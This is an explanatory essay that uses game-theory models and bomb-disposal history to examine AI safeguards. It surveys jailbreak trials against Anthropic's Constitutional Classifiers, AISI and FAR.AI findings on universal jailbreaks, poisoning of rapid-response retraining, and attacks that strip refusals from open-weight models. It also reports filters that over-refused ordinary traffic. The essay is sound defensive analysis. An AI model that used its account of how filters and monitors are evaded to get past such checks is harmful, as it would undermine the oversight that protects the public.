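This is a simple case of a Stackelberg security game. In a Stackelberg game, one player (the leader) commits to a strategy, and the other (the follower) sees it before responding. In the security version, the defender commits to the odds of protecting each target, and the attacker learns those odds and picks the best target. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) gives a small example in which commitment helps the leader, even though the follower sees the strategy. Each cell shows the leader's payoff and then the follower's.

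| | Follower: Left | Follower: Right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader: Top | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader: Bottom | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both choose at the same time, the leader plays Top, which is better for the leader whatever the follower does. The follower therefore plays Left, and the leader gets 1. But if the leader commits to playing each row half the time, Left and Right are equally good for the follower. Under the model's assumption that the follower settles ties in the leader's favour, the follower plays Right and the leader gets 2.5 on average. Without that assumption, the leader could play Bottom slightly more often and get nearly as much.

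The leader never does worse by committing than by moving at the same time as the follower, because the leader can always commit to the strategy it would have played anyway. Police at Los Angeles airport have used software based on this model to place checkpoints and dog patrols, and US air marshals have used it to assign officers to flights.

The result depends on what the attacker can see. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) shows that randomising helps only if the attacker knows the odds but not the current choice. If the attacker can also see the choice, the defender does no better than with the best fixed arrangement. An attacker who never watches the defender cannot respond to the defender's commitment, but Korzhyk and colleagues found that in many security games the Stackelberg strategy is still a best response to such an attacker. That result often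 fails when the attacker can hit several targets at once, as the IRA did in Belfast.

For commitment to help, the defender also has to know roughly what the attacker wants, and the attacker has to respond sensibly. *Zero-Determinant Strategy in Stochastic Stackelberg Asymmetric Security Game* (2023) points out that the defender loses the advantage of committing against a stubborn attacker, who keeps to one plan whatever the defender does.

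A field experiment in the Indian state of Rajasthan gives some evidence that unpredictability works outside the models. Duflo, Banerjee and Keniston (2019), in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, randomly assigned police stations to keep drink-driving checkpoints on the road judged best for catching drunk drivers, to rotate them among three roads, or to run no campaign. Rotating checkpoints reduced night accidents by 17 per cent and night deaths by 25 per cent, while fixed ones had no significant effect. Even on the road judged best, fixed checkpoints were catching slightly fewer drunk drivers per night than rotating ones after two weeks, apparently because drivers had learned to avoid them.

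If drivers learn slowly, however, the police do better by staying on the busiest road until drivers notice than by rotating. Duflo and colleagues also used a model of drivers' learning to simulate other campaigns. If drivers already had accurate beliefs about how such campaigns worked, the best campaign would last 21 days and put 75 per cent of the checkpoints on the favourite road. Given the beliefs drivers actually had, the best share was 35 per cent.

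More enforcement can make it easier for people to learn how to evade it. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) reports a randomised trial of inspections of vendors selling illegal fish in Chile. Inspections worked less well when they were predictable or frequent, because the vendors learned how to get round them. The leakage model predicts this if vendors learn something from each visit.

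### Rules that people can game

A university might notice that students from homes with many books do well, and start using the number of books to decide whom to admit. Parents could then buy books that nobody reads. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses this example to introduce a game in which one player publishes a rule for accepting people, and the other can change the features the rule uses, at some cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to the second player and rejection −1, so turning a rejection into an acceptance is worthwhile if it costs less than 2.

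Suppose a bank wants to lend to people whose true credit score is above 50. Faking each extra point costs 0.1 and a loan is worth 2, so people will add up to 20 points to get one. If the bank sets the pass mark at 50, it accepts everyone above 30. If it sets the mark at 70, it accepts only people whose true score is above 50, so it makes the right decisions even though everyone knows the rule. The drawback is that good applicants between 50 and 70 have to pay to inflate their scores.

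The main theorem extends this to rules learned from data. If the cost of a change depends only on the difference between a value for the new position and a value for the old one, an efficient algorithm can find a rule that is almost as accurate as possible after people have responded to it. For general costs, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it in every case unless P = NP.

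All of this works only if faking costs enough and the defender can estimate that cost reasonably well. If each point cost 0.01 and scores ran from 0 to 100, anyone could reach any pass mark and the rule would be useless. Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, where a spammer who removes a malicious link defeats the purpose of the message. Even with little gaming and a rough estimate of the costs, it was more accurate than a standard classifier. Harmful requests to an AI system may be similarly constrained, because they are easy to reword but the new version must still produce the harmful answer.

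### Secrecy and disclosure

Hiding the rule to stop people gaming it can backfire. In the bank example, suppose the pass mark of 70 is secret and applicants estimate it at 68. Those who started between 50 and 68 raise their scores to 68, and those between 68 and 70 think they have already passed. The bank rejects all of them, although their estimate was only two points out.

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, call the extra error from hiding a rule the "price of opacity". They show that small mistakes about the rule can cause much larger errors in the decisions, because people who respond to it cluster near the pass mark. Secrecy can also reduce error, making the "price of opacity" negative. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study people who respond to a weighted average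 of past rules because they cannot see the current one. In the worst cases, mistakes grow by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), where γ is how much weight people keep on older rules, so the factor is ten when γ = 0.9.

These results support openness more strongly at a bank than in bomb disposal. The bank wants good applicants to understand its rule and counts it as an error when they fall short, whereas a disposal team has no reason to help a bomber understand its procedure. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) makes a similar distinction: hiding randomness helps against an adversary, while openness helps when people respond to the rule in predictable ways. An AI developer has to deal with both kinds of user, since knowing what a filter blocks would help a poisoner as well as a nurse asking about overdoses.

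Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises a 2004 article by the law professor Peter Swire, who proposed comparing how much disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. An army can send instructions to its own officers without publishing them, so publication mostly helps the enemy. But the makers of widely used software have no private way to reach everyone who needs a fix, and outsiders may find flaws they missed. Swire also argued that secrecy works best against a first attack and worst against repeated attacks that take little effort, since each attempt can teach the attacker something.

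On this reasoning, the British had a good case for keeping their disposal methods secret during the war, but secrecy about a public chatbot's safeguards is less useful. It may still be worth having, since it is better for an attacker to have to spend a month finding a weakness than to be able to look it up. But the developer should plan for the secret getting out, and should let at least some outsiders test the safeguard before it does.

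### Three kinds of measure

These models suggest sorting protective measures by what happens when the adversary understands them.

| Kind of measure | Bomb disposal | AI safeguard | Once the adversary understands it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs the adversary's ignorance | A secret way to disarm a particular fuze | A filter with a hidden list of blocked phrases | It may fail completely |
| Raises the adversary's cost | Unpredictable routes and parking places | Limits on attempts, with identity checks for new accounts | It still works, but a determined adversary can pay the cost |
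| Removes the person or asset from harm | Sending a robot instead of an officer | Giving the system no access to a dangerous tool | The adversary may win without causing the worst harm |

Many measures belong to more than one kind. Random parking makes the bomber's task harder only while he doesn't know where the team will park that day, so it still depends on a secret, though one that the team replaces daily. A limit on attempts is almost useless if new accounts are free. A robot removes the officer from harm, but not the shop beside the bomb.

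The kinds also have different drawbacks. A secret method can be fast and cheap while it lasts. Making things harder for the adversary often slows down everyone else too, as with the bank's higher pass mark. Keeping something out of harm's way may mean giving up what it was useful for. For example, denying an AI system access to a company's email prevents it from leaking the email but also from answering it.

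### What the models leave out

The trap model treats p as fixed, but a bomber chooses it. If traps are expensive, he can put them in only slightly more than 2 per cent of his bombs and still keep the team working slowly. The model also averages a death with many hours of delay. That may be reasonable for an army planning a campaign, but it is harder for the officer beside the bomb to accept.

The leakage model assumes that each use has the same small chance of revealing the secret, but real leaks are often less even. One captured jammer can reveal more than a thousand successful uses would. Adversaries can also learn only part of a secret. The maker of the Europa Hotel bombs, for example, may have known that his bomb had failed but not why.

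Most of the game models include only what happens within the game. In Rajasthan, Duflo and colleagues estimated that more checks on the most popular road reduced drunk driving on the second most popular road but pushed some of it onto a third. An attacker who gives up on one target may likewise move to one that the model leaves out.

The models also start with a list of possible moves, and in much of the bomb disposal record people add to that list. For example, a calculation based on the tools of 1942 would not have included freezing a fuze's battery with liquid oxygen.

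## Experiments on AI safeguards facing attackers who adapt

Tests of AI safeguards can also miss attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Researchers often run a collection of old jailbreaks against a defence and count how many succeed. A fixed test is easy to run and repeat, which makes it useful for comparing two versions of a defence, but the people who wrote the jailbreaks had never seen the defence. The Crabtree discharger would have passed a fixed test on the fuzes of June 1940 but failed on the next type.

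In an adaptive test, attackers keep changing their approach until they get past the defence or give up. Someone trying to misuse an AI corresponds to the bomb-maker in bomb disposal. A defence that fails an adaptive test is weak, but one that passes may only have faced weak attackers. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Attacker Moves Second* that no such test can prove a defence robust.

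The early evidence comes from image recognition, where a very slight change to a picture can make a system mislabel it. Many research groups published defences that worked well against the attacks known at the time. Between 2017 and 2020, Nicholas Carlini, David Wagner, Anish Athalye, Florian Tramèr and others re-tested these defences with attacks adapted to them, and the defences regularly failed. In one of the first re-tests, Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting altered images. Variants of simple, well-known attacks were often enough. The main exception was training the model on fresh attacks, generated against its current version throughout the process, but this protects only against the kinds of attack the developer includes.

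In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues bypassed 12 recent defences for language models, most of them more than 90 per cent of the time, although the original published attack success rates for most were near zero. Against one defence that relied on a hidden check, attackers succeeded 76 per cent of the time without knowing about the check and 95 per cent of the time with full knowledge of it.

The wartime record has no comparison like the last one. Secrecy helped, but the defence still failed three times in four. This result comes from only one weak defence, though.

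*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports a similar result for a different set of safeguards. The attacks succeeded 74 per cent of the time on a model with no added defence. The success rate stayed within the margin of error of that figure for five of the six safeguards that did not use a separate guard model.

Separate filters can fail too, and several of the 12 defences were filters. Anthropic's filters for its Claude models have had much more testing than most.

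### Building a filter from written rules

Anthropic wanted to stop people from using Claude to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It was most worried about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field, because making such a weapon takes many steps and a novice can't tell whether an answer is right.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, use a simple model to show why blocking most answers might be enough. In their model, an attacker who has a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step has about a 0.6 per cent chance (0.6^10) of getting ten in a row. The real chance is probably higher, because a method that works on one step is likely to work on the next, and the attacker can look for the missing answers elsewhere.

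Anthropic builds the filters in four steps:

1. Staff write a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the model may and may not help with. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of recipes for mustard, which the rules allow, and recipes for mustard gas, which they forbid.
2. A model without refusal training writes requests in every category, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them.
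3. Other programs translate and reword these examples or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also invents new attacks to add to the collection.
4. Developers train two classifiers on all of this, together with ordinary harmless requests. The input classifier reads what the user sends. The output classifier reads Claude's answer as it appears and estimates, after every word or piece of a word, whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate goes above a set threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

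The list of permitted topics is meant to keep the filter from blocking harmless chemistry. If a new danger appears, staff can change the rules and repeat the other steps.

### The 2025 trials

For the first trial, Anthropic worked with HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part. Each tried to get Claude to answer ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. Anthropic told them how the system was designed, which made this an adaptive test. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent 4,720 hours on it (90 per cent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

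None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Nine reports answered more than six questions at that level. The best tester answered six questions in full detail across all their reports. One report at first seemed to have succeeded completely, but a software error had let part of the answer through after the filter flagged it. The most successful testers mainly exploited the grading by getting answers that scored well but were probably little use to anyone making a weapon.

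The filter also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary Claude traffic. A filter that blocks so much should be hard to get past, but hardly anyone would want to use a product that included it.

Anthropic then built a cheaper filter, for chemical weapons only, with a much longer list of permitted content.

| | Prototype | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 183 active human testers | Automated jailbreak attempts |
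| Result | No universal jailbreak | Over 95% blocked, against 14% with no classifiers |
| False refusals | About 44% of traffic refused | 0.38 percentage points more refusals than with no classifiers |
| Running cost | High | 23.7% more computing |

No system had the best figures in both columns. The 95 per cent figure comes from attacks that Anthropic prepared in advance, although some were new and others specifically targeted filters. A filter that lets through more than 4 per cent of attempts also gives little protection against someone who can keep trying.

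Sharma and colleagues showed that the filters add much more protection than refusal training. They ran a sample of the human testers' prompts through different versions of the system. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16 per cent of them, and refusal training reduced this only to 14 per cent. Adding the input filter reduced it to 2 per cent, and adding both filters to 0.5 per cent. The starting figure was probably so low because many of the testers' questions were no longer really harmful after being reworded to get past the filters.

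In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get a guarded version of Claude to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats with it and spent about 3,700 hours. Four people got through all eight questions, all in the last two days, so a five-day test would have recorded no complete success. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be universal and another to be borderline.

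The conditions favoured the attackers because Anthropic did not change the filter during the week and an automated grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough. Someone trying to make a real weapon would have to test the instructions in a laboratory to find that out.

### The 2026 versions

Testers later found 13 "high-risk vulnerabilities" in the first filter design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines these as attacks that get answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions. Testers took advantage of the fact that the output classifier judged each answer without seeing the question.

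Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier" that evaluates the question and answer together. This increased the computation required by 50%, so they added a first filter that uses less computation, checks every exchange, and passes only suspicious ones to the exchange classifier. Finally, they replaced the first filter with a probe, a simple calculation on the numbers that Claude already produces internally while writing an answer.

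A probe takes very little computation to run. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 internal numbers per layer, it needs about 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word). A small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a second classifier, and the system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45.

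| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused | Computing cost relative to older filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Two stages with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The cost saving is large. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds only about 1 per cent to the cost of running a model. It also reports that false refusals fell by 87 per cent, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent, but the 0.38 comes from an earlier test of a different filter. In the table, refusals fell by about a third, and the two-stage system without a probe refused even less often.

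It is less clear that the final system is harder to beat. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found no universal jailbreak, but they made fewer attempts than on any other system. If it had been as weak as the older filters, they would have found 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12 per cent chance of finding no more than one. The three newer systems are too close to rank. They also didn't all protect the same Claude model, and the questions and rewards changed between some tests.

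A reward programme can also miss jailbreaks that a better-equipped attacker would find. In the programme for the two-stage system, no single jailbreak got the system to answer all the questions in enough detail. Experts working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, although they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

In February 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced what it believed was the first fully automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports a test of this attack on three Claude models with 25 harmful biology prompts. Between 92 and 100 per cent of the prompts got past Anthropic's latest deployed classifier, and the models lost less than 5 per cent of their ability.

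That last figure matters because earlier jailbreaks had often made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74 per cent on a difficult science test, but only 32 and 49 per cent under two of them. Cunningham and colleagues had warned that attackers could probably find methods that did less damage, and this happened within months.

The filters may still be useful despite these results, because most would-be misusers lack the skill or the money for an attack like this. The provider may also close accounts that make many attempts as part of an automated search. But the filters now seem more like a way to make attacks more difficult and expensive than a way to keep out a capable team.

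When Anthropic released its model Fable 5 in June 2026, it accepted far more false alarms in return for more protection. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the filters block on purpose. With this margin in place, a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the filters reaches material that is unlikely to do harm. The margin also blocks some legitimate requests, just as a bank that raises its pass mark turns away more good applicants.

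The early results for Fable 5 were good. According to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, a public reward programme with about 100,000 attempts over 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak and only two that worked on particular tasks, both fairly simple. However, people spent more than three times as many hours on the 2025 demo.

### Retraining after an attack

A developer who doesn't expect a filter to hold can plan to repair it quickly. *Rapid Response* (2024) studies ways to update a defence using a few examples of a new jailbreak. A model writes many variations on the examples, and the developer retrains the filter on them. The researchers tested this against the jailbreaks they had seen and against variants they had held back, while also trying to avoid refusing ordinary users' requests. The held-back variants are the more realistic test, because an attacker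 whose method stops working will probably alter it before giving up.

In June 2026 researchers at Amazon found a way round the cybersecurity safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5. Less than three weeks after the US government acted on their report, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding. The 99 per cent figure covers only the technique Amazon reported, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would work against someone who had studied it.

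The repair took less time than the six weeks the British Army took between Captain Stewardson's death and the first Europa Hotel bomb, and no one died before it was made. But Amazon reported its technique, which a malicious user would have kept secret.

Retraining can also correct a filter that blocks too much. Fable 5 originally refused nearly all biology questions and passed them to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff spent several weeks rewriting the rules with expert advice, then retrained the classifier. This cut biology requests going to the weaker model by about 85 per cent. Professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology remained blocked.

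Rapid response has two weaknesses that faster retraining can't fix. It starts only after somebody notices a harmful answer, and *Rapid Response* assumes that the user has already received the answer by then. This delay may be acceptable if the attacker needs hundreds more answers, but the response comes too late if he needed only one.

The other weakness is that attackers supply the examples. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid Poison* that an attacker could corrupt the training data that the process generates. The retrained filter then blocked harmless requests, or let through jailbreaks of a kind that the developer had explicitly trained it to catch. The equivalent in bomb disposal would be Germany dropping fuzes designed to mislead Gough's scientists. Developers can guard against this by checking the new examples, but checking slows down a method that depends on speed.

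### Making refusals hard to remove

An open-weight model comes without these filters, so its only safeguard is its refusal training. The developer now has the role of the fuze designer, and the person removing the refusals has that of the disposal officer.

During training, a developer can make a model tamper-resistant by repeatedly simulating an attacker who retrains it to remove its refusals, then adjusting the parameters so that the simulated attack fails. Another method is meant to slow any harmful retraining. Both are meant to increase the number of training steps an attacker needs, where a step is one small adjustment to the parameters after the model has processed a batch of examples.

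Papers on these defences frequently report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, according to *TamperBench* (2026). When other researchers attacked the defences, the best one lasted only several hundred steps. A defence that lasts 500 steps instead of the claimed 10,000 provides one twentieth of the protection, and 500 steps is little work for many models. In May 2026, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) also found such defences vulnerable.

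This repeats what happened with image recognition, where defences that did well in their inventors' tests did badly in other people's. Another problem is that each group has used its own attacks and measure of success. *TamperBench* tries to correct this by running the same nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, some with added defences. It also includes retraining without harmful intent, since adapting a model to an ordinary task can accidentally weaken its refusals.

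The ZUS 40 is the closest wartime equivalent to a tamper-resistant model, because it too made something hard to remove. But much of its effectiveness came from killing people who made mistakes, whereas someone who fails to alter a model is unharmed, has a record of what went wrong, and can try something else the same day.

The ZUS 40 also had to work only until the delay fuze above it went off, whereas the refusals in an open-weight model have to last for as long as anyone might want to misuse it. Each bomb had its own ZUS 40, so making one bomb safe did nothing to make the next one safe. But once one skilled person has removed a model's refusals, he can publish the altered copy for everyone else to use. Even if a defence withstood 10,000 steps, only one person would have to get past it.

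Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. An attacker who removes the model's refusals then finds much less, and has to teach the model the missing subject. Leaving the material out is more like steaming the explosive out of a bomb than protecting its fuze.

The developer has to decide how much to leave out. Discarding every document with a dangerous passage also loses the harmless parts, such as most of a microbiology textbook. Token-level filtering removes only the dangerous words or pieces of words. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a survey of papers from January 2026, reports that it improves on document-level filtering.

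But a filtered model can still acquire the missing knowledge. The same survey describes an experiment in which further training closed up to 71 per cent of the gap in harmful capability between open-weight models and stronger ones. The experiment didn't test filtered models, but it suggests that further training could give them knowledge they initially lacked. Someone who already has the dangerous documents can also give them to the model and ask for help understanding them, so filtering should work best against people who don't know what to look for.

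### Testers and real attackers

Laboratory tests are better at showing whether someone can break a safeguard than how many people would try. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence worked, not how hard it was to break. That is a sensible way to test a defence, but their 90 per cent success rate does not mean that nine out of ten real attackers would succeed.

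Tests with human volunteers give more information about effort. In Anthropic's first trial, active testers spent an average of about 26 hours each, whereas a government weapons programme could employ people full-time for a year. Sharma and colleagues estimated the hours from usage logs and partly from testers' own reports, so the total is uncertain and may be too high.

The rewards may have affected what testers looked for. Anthropic paid for answers with half the detail of an unguarded model's, so a tester who reached that level had little reason to keep going. Someone with a universal jailbreak who wanted to build a weapon, or sell the jailbreak to someone who did, might not report it for $15,000. On the other hand, testers had permission to attack the system, while a real attacker risks losing an account or attracting the police. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

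Real attackers also have options that a test usually rules out, such as switching to a less protected model. Some may need only a few answers. In the first Anthropic trial, only four reports included a success on the hardest question, while more than 30 included one on the easiest, so an average over ten questions is a poor guide to whether an attacker could get one particular answer.

Even deciding whether an attack succeeded is difficult when a model does the grading. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* reports that its grader refused to score 240 of 8,003 responses, apparently because it mistook them for requests it should decline. Counting those responses as failed attacks would have lowered the measured success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for each defence.

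A forbidden answer may also give an attacker nothing new. In the Amazon case, Fable 5 wrote code showing how to exploit one software flaw. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including some much weaker ones, and all of them could do it.

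## AI safeguards in use

By December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a universal jailbreak for every AI system whose safeguards it had tested. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the jailbroken systems answered forbidden requests nearly as accurately as a similarly capable model with no safeguards. In these tests, AISI's experts act as the misuser, who corresponds to the bomb-maker in bomb disposal.

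### How long a jailbreak takes

A pass-or-fail test would have given all these systems the same result. AISI also measures how long its experts need to get past the safeguards, and those times vary widely. In its comparison of two unnamed leading systems released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to get help with biological misuse from one and more than seven hours from the other, about 40 times as long.

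The time taken to break a safeguard is more useful than knowing only whether it broke, because it better indicates the effort an attack takes. Someone who would give up after an evening could break the first system but probably not the second. Developers can also use the time to see that a change has helped, even though the safeguard still fails eventually.

But the 40-fold difference is only a rough guide. The expert used an already public jailbreak on the first system but had to invent one for the second. If the seven-hour jailbreak had leaked before the developer fixed it, the next attacker might have needed only 10 minutes. The comparison also covers just two systems, so one lucky guess could have changed the ratio greatly.

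Times also vary within a single model. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Davies, who works at AISI, also found open-weight models about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much effort a developer has spent on each kind of request. Capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to attack (R² = 0.097), so more capable models were not reliably harder to break.

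AISI briefly tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, before its release. Anthropic reported that AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak but did not complete one, and that it still knew of none at the end of the month. No other model in these results came as close to withstanding AISI's testing, but a short test is weak evidence of robustness. In Anthropic's week-long public trial in 2025, no participant fully succeeded until the last two days.

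AISI did better against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that summer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in every round of testing, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. The testers could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and the reasoning of its monitoring model, and could immediately see what the classifiers had flagged. An ordinary attacker would have had none of this access and would probably have taken longer.

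FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures the difficulty of jailbreaking a model in money instead. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it built a toolkit that automatically combines known jailbreak techniques, and tested it on four models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. Developing an attack that worked in every field cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The toolkit found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

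The two GPT-5.6 results are compatible. Before releasing the model, OpenAI had worked to block the jailbreaks that AISI reported, and AISI's experts could design new attacks, whereas the toolkit recombined old ones. The $14,000 estimate therefore applies to an attacker who relies on known techniques, and a skilled attacker might need much less.

### Finding and repairing failures

Most recorded safeguard failures were found by people the developer had invited to look for them. Anthropic started a new reward programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 at the end of June 2026, and set up a team to watch for reports day and night. OpenAI pays outside firms to attack its models and also searches for jailbreaks automatically.

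For GPT-5.6, that search used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0 per cent of a set of hacking tasks under the best jailbreak found, almost the same as the 83.6 per cent it solved without a jailbreak. With the safeguards on, it solved 10 per cent under that jailbreak, which fell to zero after OpenAI changed the safeguards.

Few developers publish how long a repair took, but there are some dates.

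| Failure | Found by | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | A US government testing centre | Within one business day of the report |
| Jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, 2026 | Four private firms | At most about five weeks, before release |
| A way round Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, 2026 | Amazon | Within 18 days of the US government's response |

The fastest repair was to a product that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. The product had two flaws, which the American testers at first thought were harmless, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The testers then combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks the AI itself. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker impersonate the user on other websites. The flaws were conventional software errors, which are probably easier to fix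 than a classifier that misjudges a request.

None of these times includes the period before anyone reported the problem, so a flaw that OpenAI repaired in a day might have been open to attack for weeks.

A repair may also stop one jailbreak and leave similar ones working. AISI told OpenAI that it expected further testing of GPT-5.6 to find more jailbreaks like those it had already reported. OpenAI's older repairs seem to have lasted, however. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that previously known cybersecurity jailbreaks no longer produced working exploits on the new model that September. A search for new techniques found some that worked, and OpenAI changed the safeguards again.

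Account bans make an attack harder even when the filter has a weakness. OpenAI turned off its bans while AISI tested the company's biological safeguards in 2025. AISI sent more than a dozen reports between May and August and judged the safeguards much stronger by the end. By then, developing a universal jailbreak set off so many warnings that, in OpenAI's view, a real attacker would probably have been banned before finishing. This is another reason to measure how long an attack takes, since seven hours of attempts give a monitor far more to detect than 10 minutes.

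OpenAI's monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 80.6 per cent of a deliberately difficult set of dangerous cybersecurity cases. If it had the same chance of catching each of three conversations, and each result were independent, it would miss all three about 0.7 per cent of the time (0.194³). But an attacker who found wording that reliably evaded the monitor could use it in every conversation.

A developer can also respond without banning an account. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can refuse a wider range of requests from accounts OpenAI has flagged as high risk. Anthropic stores all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests. This applies to every customer, including businesses that would prefer Anthropic to store nothing.

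### One model released in two forms

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. Anyone could use Fable 5, which has strict classifiers. Mythos 5, without the cybersecurity safeguards, went only to a small group of organisations that defend important software and infrastructure.

When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, and the user receives a notice. The classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy Fable 5's abilities into a competing model. Because a false alarm produces a weaker answer rather than a refusal, Anthropic could set the classifiers to flag far more requests.

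The classifiers were triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. The rate varied widely between users, since at launch most biology and chemistry requests went to Opus 4.8. Fortune (2026) reports that some users had previously complained that Anthropic's filters blocked too much. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company expected fewer harmless requests to go to the weaker model over time.

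The weak point of this arrangement is that Fable 5 has all the abilities of Mythos 5, so a jailbreak that gets past the classifiers gives an attacker access to them. In bomb disposal terms, the explosive is still in the bomb. Only the requests that go to Opus 4.8 have the stronger kind of protection, because Opus 4.8 is a weaker model and cannot give an attacker abilities it lacks.

Restricted access depends on knowing who is using the account. OpenAI has a similar scheme. With standard safeguards, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4 per cent of requests for code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, compared with 92 per cent in the version for approved defenders. A stolen defender's account would therefore be very useful to a criminal, and OpenAI requires individual members of its cybersecurity programme to use stronger account security.

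Anthropic faced the identity problem three days after the launch, when the US government responded to Amazon's report by barring foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. For most customers, the main consequence of the safeguard failure was losing Fable 5 for almost three weeks.

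### Where refused attackers go

An attacker who cannot get past one model's safeguards can try another model, much as the IRA attacked places outside London's security cordon. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in November 2026 that attackers were using cheap open models, or commercial ones through illicitly resold access.

These two routes defeat different safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model can't filter its use, ban users or repair it later. Someone who buys resold access still has to get past the provider's filters. But identity checks apply to the seller, and if the provider bans the account, the buyer can look for another seller.

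Open models are also catching up. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that two recent open models performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Even a perfect safeguard on the best closed model might therefore keep a particular hacking ability from determined attackers for only about half a year.

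That delay can still be valuable. AISI calls it an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know what is coming and can prepare. A software company could use the closed model to find and fix its own flaws before attackers have an open model good enough to exploit them. The buffer helps only if defenders use it, and it has shrunk by two or three months.

It is uncertain how much misuse has moved to other models because of safeguards. The Centre's statement covers what attackers were using, but does not show that they had tried a better-protected model first. They may have wanted something cheap. FAR.AI thinks a refused attacker will probably try several models, which is plausible, but its experiment measured the models' defences, not attackers' behaviour. Better evidence would be a count of attacks using each model before and after one developer tightened its safeguards, like the comparison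 of roads in the Rajasthan police experiment.

### Failure, weakening and harm

News of a jailbreak can be evidence that a particular safeguard failed, that safeguards in general are weakening, or that AI is causing more harm. The first claim is often easy to prove because another tester can repeat the attack.

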